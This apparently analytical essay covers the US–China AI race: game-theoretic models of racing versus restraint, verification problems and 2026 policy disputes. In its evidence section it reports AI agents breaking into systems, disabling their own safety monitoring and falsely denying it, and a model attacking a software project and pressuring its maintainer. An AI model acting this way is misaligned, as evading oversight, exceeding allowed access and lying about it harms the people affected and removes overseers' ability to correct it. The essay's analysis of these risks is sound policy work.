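The percentages, which are not forecasts, are high partly because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that no team can decide against building AI. But the mechanism does not depend on those assumptions, and it applies to companies as well as countries. Even if the United States stopped China's AI programme, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be racing one another. Merging them into a national project would improve safety by reducing the number of teams, but some of that gain would be lost if the merger also made China more hostile.

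### The case for racing turned against itself

In December 2024, a month after the US-China commission proposed its crash programme, Katzke and Futerman published *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that anyone who believes this should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

The first danger is war, because rival nuclear powers would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. It might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project of that size. Or its rivals might believe they could win, which implies a very close race with no time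 to spare for safety.

An AGI able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to the state that built it if that state could not control it. It would probably have improved very quickly, since rivals would otherwise have had time to catch up or intervene. Such rapid improvement would leave little time to develop methods of control.

Whoever controlled an AGI would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become much easier. An American project meant to protect liberal democracy could end up destroying it, especially if a few people developed the AGI quickly and in secret.

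The argument against racing works best against people who believe AGI would bring the winner a final victory. Someone who expects large benefits but no final victory can reply that a system too weak to dominate China is less likely to provoke a war or a coup. But on that view, there is also less reason to take risks to win the race.

Rendall and colleagues list slightly different dangers: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control. If China is not yet racing to superintelligence, an American sprint could persuade it to start, and the United States might then be overtaken.

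Rendall and colleagues think a race could lead to war even if nobody planned one. Governments with less time to decide might let AI control the launch of nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Each side might also secretly hack the other's forces and enter a crisis believing it would win. They are less sure about a deliberate preventive attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in its development. Such complacency would make war less likely but increase the risk of losing control of the AI.

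### If the rival races regardless

The usual reply is that restraint achieves nothing if China races anyway. Katzke and Futerman show why this reply is reasonable. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If American leaders consider these outcomes equally bad, they should build it, even though doing so risks everyone's lives.

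Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that no rival is certain to race, and that an American race makes a Chinese one more likely. The chance that China will race therefore depends partly on American policy, and American leaders should not treat the 20 per cent in the example as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race.

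Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine how the choice of whether to race changes when one state is ahead. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything.

Their formulas show how bad a catastrophe has to be before restraint serves a state's interest. In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states with little technological uncertainty, each will hold back if the other does once a catastrophe is worth about −1.6 or less. Each will hold back regardless of the other only if a catastrophe is worth about −8.9 or less. If the states are twice as uncertain about the technology, the thresholds become about −0.8 and −2.2, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances of winning.

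When the states are unequal, racing can serve the weaker state's interest but not the leader's. Suppose a catastrophe is worth −2 and the leader would win nine times out of ten if both were equally careful. The leader should then hold back regardless of what its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The rival should race even if the leader holds back, because taking that risk is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It suggests that a wider American lead, which supporters of chip controls want, could make the United States more willing to be careful and China less so.

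The model's "moratorium" is also milder than the word suggests, because a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first and enjoy the full benefits of winning. The model therefore compares careful with careless development, and it offers less support for an agreement never to build superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cite the open letters of 2023, an international declaration that year and Biden's order on AI safety. Trump has since revoked that order, so the trend has not been steady. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper and those by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and by Rendall and colleagues, so the three papers do not represent three independent opinions.

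A state that cannot stop its rival has an option besides racing or doing nothing. Frelinger and Mueller recommend a strategy of resilience, which aims neither to win the race nor to slow it.

### Whether states could check each other

Even if two states both preferred restraint, each would need a way to check that the other was holding back. Katzke and Futerman argue that checks far from perfect could be enough, because both states would lose so much in a race. In their illustrative payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will.

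That figure depends on the numbers they chose. The required confidence is 33 per cent in the final version of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, which assumes that cooperation brings extra benefits, but it was 89 per cent in the worked example above, where q was 6 per cent and p was 8 per cent. Imperfect checks are enough only if both states believe that mutual restraint is much better for them than racing alone, and a government that thinks it can control superintelligence will not believe that.

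Katzke and Futerman also think cheating would be hard to hide, because inspectors could combine satellite images of large data centres with whistleblower reports and monitoring devices on chips. They admit that states could not control AI in general this way, because military and civilian uses are too similar, but they expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary AI development.

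That distinction has become harder to draw. Companies now use the same models for AI research that they sell to customers, and may do the research and serve customers in the same data centre. Katzke and Futerman rely on earlier work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on which technologies arms control can cover. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI recognisable, such as separate hardware.

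The checks may also work for only a limited time. As algorithms improve, developers will need less hardware to build a dangerous system, and small data centres are easier to hide than large ones. An agreement could still be worthwhile if it gave researchers several years to work out how to control such systems.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the danger of losing control of AI is a reason to race. He says a country with a "healthy lead" can give up part of it by slowing down to make its AI safe when the risk is greatest, while a country with a rival close behind cannot.

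The argument is sound but incomplete. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows it is far enough ahead takes every precaution. But a country must first gain such a lead, know that it has one, and then choose to slow down. AI companies have rarely led their rivals by more than a few months, and a theft could wipe out a lead while the leader worked on safety.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would choose to slow down, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to attack while the United States reaches superintelligence, and then to accept American terms.

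Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing is supposed to gain time for safety work but actually reduces it. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much safety research also tests whether a system is dangerous, which helps only if the developer can stop when it is. Some of the necessary work is political, and better models don't let governments write laws or reach agreements with other countries twice as fast.

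Supporters of racing argue, reasonably, that slower progress in AI would also slow technical safety research, because researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones and can use advanced models to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true. In that case, the best policy would be to build capable models and then spend a long time studying each one, which a close race makes difficult.

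A government can also improve safety in other countries without being ahead of them. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues likewise propose sharing methods of controlling AI, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

### Whether faster development could be safer

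The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the same collection that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states do not know what their rivals can do or what they would fight over. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster move to AGI would shorten that uncertain period.

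Kreps also expects AGI itself to help keep the peace. Leaders could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade and to spot consequences they had overlooked. If both sides used similar simulations, they would be less likely to misread each other.

Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments and companies could observe one another's progress through signs such as published test results and the size of training runs. Companies and states in a close race have good reason to hide these things, and Kreps acknowledges that a state might disadvantage itself by disclosing its progress when its rival did not. She also thought in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Shortening that wait by a decade might be worth some risk, but if AGI could arrive within two or three years, hurrying would avoid much less uncertainty.

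Kreps addresses a different risk from Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. Knowing exactly how close a rival is can prevent a war from starting by mistake, but it can also tempt a developer to skip safety tests. A government deciding how open to be would have to judge which danger was greater at the time.

### What evidence bears on the risk

There is no record of past superintelligences from which to estimate q or p, but surveys of AI researchers are one substitute. Roussel and colleagues report that median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, which is also the threshold in the worked example. In the large 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes of that severity. Roussel and colleagues use these surveys to support their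 figure of 15 per cent, but the figure is not calculated from them. The researchers were also not asked how much a race would change the risk.

Incidents in 2026 are more direct evidence that developers do not fully control their systems. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). In June one of its agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government did not hear about the breach until September, though the prime minister called its direct effects minor.

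Four days after the October count, OpenAI described two cases that bear more closely on loss of control. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one had falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation for it.

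Anthropic's models have misbehaved too. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026), examined a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often. Their output also identified the scenario as a test more often, so it is unclear how they would behave if they treated the situation as real.

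People did not permanently lose control in any of these cases, and the reported harm was small. The number of cases is also a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because it depends on how many tasks they carry out and how much a company chooses to disclose. The cases are still a reason to revise the view that q is practically zero, because the agents that weakened their own monitoring interfered with what people would need to notice and correct a more serious failure.

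*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Outsiders cannot inspect the models. But the employees know them better than the researchers surveyed in 2023 could have, and such fears do not help their companies sell products.

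Evidence is harder to find on the gap between p and q, which determines whether a state should hold back when its rival is racing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that under their safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may all relax their safeguards if competitors do. He adds that companies sometimes held models back for many months around 2023, whereas by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. Better testing methods explain some of this change, but he thinks competition does too.

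There is also evidence that companies do not always put competition ahead of safety. After the Axios report, OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. But a company can still use an unreleased model to develop the next one, and Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The evidence suggests that p is higher than q, but not by how much. Shorter testing periods and a clause in three companies' policies are weak support for a gap as large as 10 percentage points. On this evidence, a selfish state therefore has a better reason to hold back if its rival might also hold back than if its rival is certain to race.

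## The 2026 dispute over slowing down, and the US–China talks

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies said they wanted to slow AI development, and President Trump answered that he did not want to give up the American lead over China. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met three times that year and began to discuss the dangers of AI. A self-interested state has more reason to hold back if its rival might do the same, so the American decision depends heavily on whether such talks can make Chinese restraint believable.

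### From Beijing to "Pacing the Frontier"

The first meeting took place in Beijing from 13 to 15 May and was mostly about issues other than AI. The United States wanted a calmer trade war and a steady supply of rare earth minerals, while China wanted jet engines, semiconductors and a change in American policy on Taiwan, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) records an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability".

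An article from a research centre at China's Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), uses almost the same phrase and credits the meeting with making the handling of AI more pragmatic. Specialists in a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, were less sure what the newly announced channels for dialogue would achieve.

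The subject became more urgent on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They had also hacked into a second company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

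A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). By early August it had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026).

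The signatories wanted the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but their letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That made it easy to sign, and OpenAI endorsed it as a company. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that AI development might "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. Still, the request was practical, because neither companies nor governments can rely on an agreement to slow down until they can check that the others are keeping it.

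### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked together on attacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

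He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
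3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In October it gave six staff members of the non-profit METR this kind of access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

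Amodei proposed that companies keep training models but take longer to make each one safe. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling advanced ones. He considered current models good enough to study, and thought "an extra year or two" of work on them before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

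The plan also limited how far American companies could slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) highlights a passage in which Amodei says democracies can slow only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, China could pull ahead and might then dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore accepted most of the race argument, including the need to stay ahead of China, and used it to decide how cautious the United States could be.

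According to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), Altman and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis backed the call, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

The next day, at his golf resort in Ireland, Trump was asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that some guardrails were possible, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never happen. His view, as Superville and Tang (2026) summarise it in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, was that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. A day later he called the warnings "a hoax".

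Winning the race might protect Americans from a threatening Chinese system, but it would not stop an American company from losing control of its own system, which was the danger Amodei had described. The American lead over China did not prevent OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

The administration had also shown that it was willing to hold back American AI. Garekar reports that in June it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control law because there was no law on AI safety. Officials evidently thought that briefly delaying two of the country's best models would not make the US lose the race.

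Congress was divided, though less sharply than the companies and the president were. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but warned against losing the American edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted "decisive action" to slow development. Neither said what Congress should do.

*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the slowdown an American strategy of containment, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Amodei had only asked for a slowdown. Trump and the Chinese media drew opposite conclusions about whom the plan would help, probably because they were reacting to different parts of it. Trump objected to a slower pace at home, while a Chinese reader could see that the plan was meant to keep China behind.

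### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and now co-chair of a White House advisory council, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would use regulation to keep newer rivals out. He also told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", because they could slow down whenever they liked. He suggested that they were worried about lawsuits, since they would be liable if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

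Anthropic's position gives the charge some force. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's speed tends to preserve the current ranking, which benefits the leader. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that an unregulated race for customers and investors is dangerous, but he concludes that the AI industry should not be its own regulator.

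Sacks is less convincing when he says that companies need nobody's permission to slow down. One company can slow down alone, but it will lose customers and staff to competitors that carry on. Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei asked for government support for this kind of coordination.

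The point about lawsuits also supports Amodei's position more than Sacks's. A company faces enormous liability only if its models could enable an enormous attack, so the danger is real even though the company's reasons for caution may be selfish. Trump's version of the criticism contradicts Sacks's. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", but rules that would ruin the leading companies are a poor way to protect them from competition.

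### A lead in what, by how much and for how long

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, has a different objection. He thinks Amodei says a Chinese lead would be dangerous but does not explain why. Bauschard does agree that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that it needs defences against Chinese drones and cyberattacks.

A country can lead in the test scores of its best models, in robotics, in cyber defence or in the number of factories that use AI without leading in all of them. The United States might have the best system for mathematics while China uses AI in more hospitals and vehicles. Bauschard asks what a lead would allow one side to do to the other. China would have a serious advantage if it could disable American weapons with a cyberattack that the United States could neither detect nor recover from. A slightly higher test score that lasted only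 until the next American release would matter much less.

Amodei's example of drones shows the gap in his argument. Besides a better model, a drone force needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained units. These depend on a country's industry as much as on its AI, and a software lead of a few months might be over before the factories were ready.

The best reply is that a lead in one field could spread to others. If AI can automate AI research, the country ahead in it might soon have better systems for designing drones, breaking into networks and running factories. This is the familiar intelligence explosion argument, and it is a more direct answer to "lead in what?" than drones are. It does not show how long the lead would last. Automating research would also make the American lead itself more dangerous, because it is the process that Amodei thinks people may fail to control.

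Bauschard says Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control, yet treating it as an obedient tool of the state whenever he discusses China. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei also says that Chinese projects would risk losing control. Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" that risk is weaker, because he says in the same essay that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

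Finally, Bauschard worries about how Beijing would react to an overwhelming American lead. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it was too late. Proponents of deterrence by sabotage expect a similar reaction. Amodei thinks a lead would leave room for caution, but it could also lead China to hurry.

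### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety work, but the American lead over China is probably only about six months. If American companies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, the rest of that time has to come from a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown.

The plan relies on export controls to lengthen the US lead and on talks to persuade China to slow down, but each makes the other harder. If both countries slowed equally, China would stay in second place and short of chips, so it would be accepting a permanent disadvantage unless it got something in return. Japan accepted a similar disadvantage in 1922, when it signed a naval treaty that allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty.

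China might accept the disadvantage if it feared uncontrolled AI more than being second. The warning in the Party journal *Qiushi* about an intelligence explosion is a small sign that some people near the leadership are thinking about this risk. Washington could also offer something in exchange, such as more chips, but Amodei's plan rules that out.

Slowing down may set the United States back less than these figures imply, because Chinese companies learn from American models. If American companies move more slowly, Chinese companies will have less to copy and may slow down too. How much they would slow depends on how heavily they rely on imitation, which is still in dispute.

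In November, Amodei (2026) made the proposal more precise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law based on five principles: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the overall pace of development. The government could block risky training. The speed limit might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already runs a 14-day version, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

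Such a limit could set a company back. Suppose an American company builds a new model every six months, is six months ahead of a Chinese rival working at the same pace, and has to stop all work on its next model during the wait.

| Wait after each new model | Lead lost with each model | Time until the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About half a month | About 7 years |
| 60 days | 2 months | 2 years |
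| 90 days | 3 months | 18 months |

The actual loss would be smaller than these figures, because researchers could keep working with the older model. But the figures become more accurate if the newest model is doing much of the research, as Amodei expects. In that case, a wait of two or three months could continue for about a year. After that, either China would have to adopt a similar wait or the lead would have to be longer.

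In this second essay Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) had already sided with Trump against the September plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. However, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI also says it wants to pace development.

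### The White House accord

Between Amodei's two essays, the White House offered the companies a compromise that did not limit the pace of AI development. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

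The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it mentions possible future "laws or regulations". The two sides of the September dispute read it differently. Amodei signed it and called it only "a start", while Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety without a law.

In December the White House added deadlines. The companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

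The accord overlaps with the first step of Amodei's plan, since both would let outsiders see how companies work. But the accord sets no limit on the pace of development, so a company could pass every audit and still develop its next model as fast as possible. Outside inspection would still help if Washington later wanted to limit the pace, because auditors who already knew the companies could tell whether they were complying.

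### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Xi visited Washington in late September, days before the companies signed the accord. The White House announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

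These details came from the American side. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House statements. Xi did say during the visit that AI must develop under human control, as he had said in Shanghai in July. The two governments' own statements therefore overlapped less than the American announcement suggested.

The channel could still prevent a serious mistake. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network while looking for the answers to a test. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers. Washington could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before Beijing retaliated. For this to work, Beijing would have to believe the explanation, and the company would have to tell Washington quickly. Australia, an American ally, waited about three months to hear that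 an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day new American limits on China's access to chips took effect. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had both shown a strong interest in superintelligence but had not discussed a definition. Since his administration uses the term for all AI, it is hard to tell whether the guardrails would apply to machines beyond human ability, chatbots or both.

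The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment covers far more decisions but may require less human control over each, because "involved" could mean approving every strike or only switching the system on.

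Neither commitment limits how fast anyone develops AI. In public, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position fits China's wider claim to favour cooperation over a race, and he gives up little by taking it as long as Washington refuses.

### How broad the talks should be

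Analysts at the Brookings Institution have favoured keeping the US–China talks narrow, while the Council on Foreign Relations would combine them with pressure on China. Others want the talks to also cover the pace of AI development. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, said on American television in September that he hoped the two countries could agree on "mutual slowing".

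The agreements so far are narrow. An incident channel does not require either country to reveal its best models or give up a lead, so the dispute over chips need not block it. But this approach does not address what worries Amodei and Coxon most, because the two governments could warn each other promptly about every accident and still hurry to automate AI research.

Amodei is among those who would combine talks with pressure. He applauds the incident channel but doesn't want Washington to loosen export controls. The Shenzhen meeting showed that China will keep talking while the United States tightens its controls, but it isn't evidence that the pressure won any concession, because Xi already favoured human control of AI before the new rule.

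Broad talks would address the main danger, but they would need far more trust. To agree on a common pace, each country would have to know roughly how much of the other's research was being done by AI, and private companies hold most of that evidence. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence before publication, even though both are American. The two countries could sensibly get the incident channel working first, then use it to exchange information about AI that improves itself, and discuss limits only later. This might take years, but the timeframe in Amodei's September warning was 6 to 12 months.

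### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Countries that cannot win an AI race have little to gain from thinking of AI as a race. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

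Burnham's proposal shifts the focus from which country gets the most advanced AI to whether any country can control it. This suits Britain, which would depend on foreign AI whether the United States or China came first, and would gain influence by hosting the negotiations. China has similar reasons for promoting its own AI organisation in Shanghai.

Parts of the compact should be acceptable to both the US and China. Xi and Trump have already agreed to a channel for incidents and to human involvement in military decisions, and American companies have promised to hire outside auditors. Binding rules would be much harder to agree on, because the G20 works by consensus and Trump rejected global regulation 11 days before Burnham spoke.

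Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. Waiting for other countries makes sense for rules about the global pace of AI, but Britain could require incident reports or independent checks without waiting for the US or China.

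### American public opinion

Most Americans are closer to Amodei than to Trump on the speed of AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the pollster AP-NORC reported that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The article also compares five surveys, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in each.

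These answers do not show how much of a lead over China Americans would give up for a slower pace. People can think AI is moving too fast and still want their country to stay ahead, as Amodei does. The answers may also reflect more immediate complaints about data centres. During the 2026 election campaign, Superville and Tang reported growing alarm in both parties about the farmland, water and electricity that data centres use.

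The politics may change in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress after winning the midterm elections. Jeffries has said he wants to slow development, so a law like the one Amodei proposed has a better chance than it did in September. It would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.
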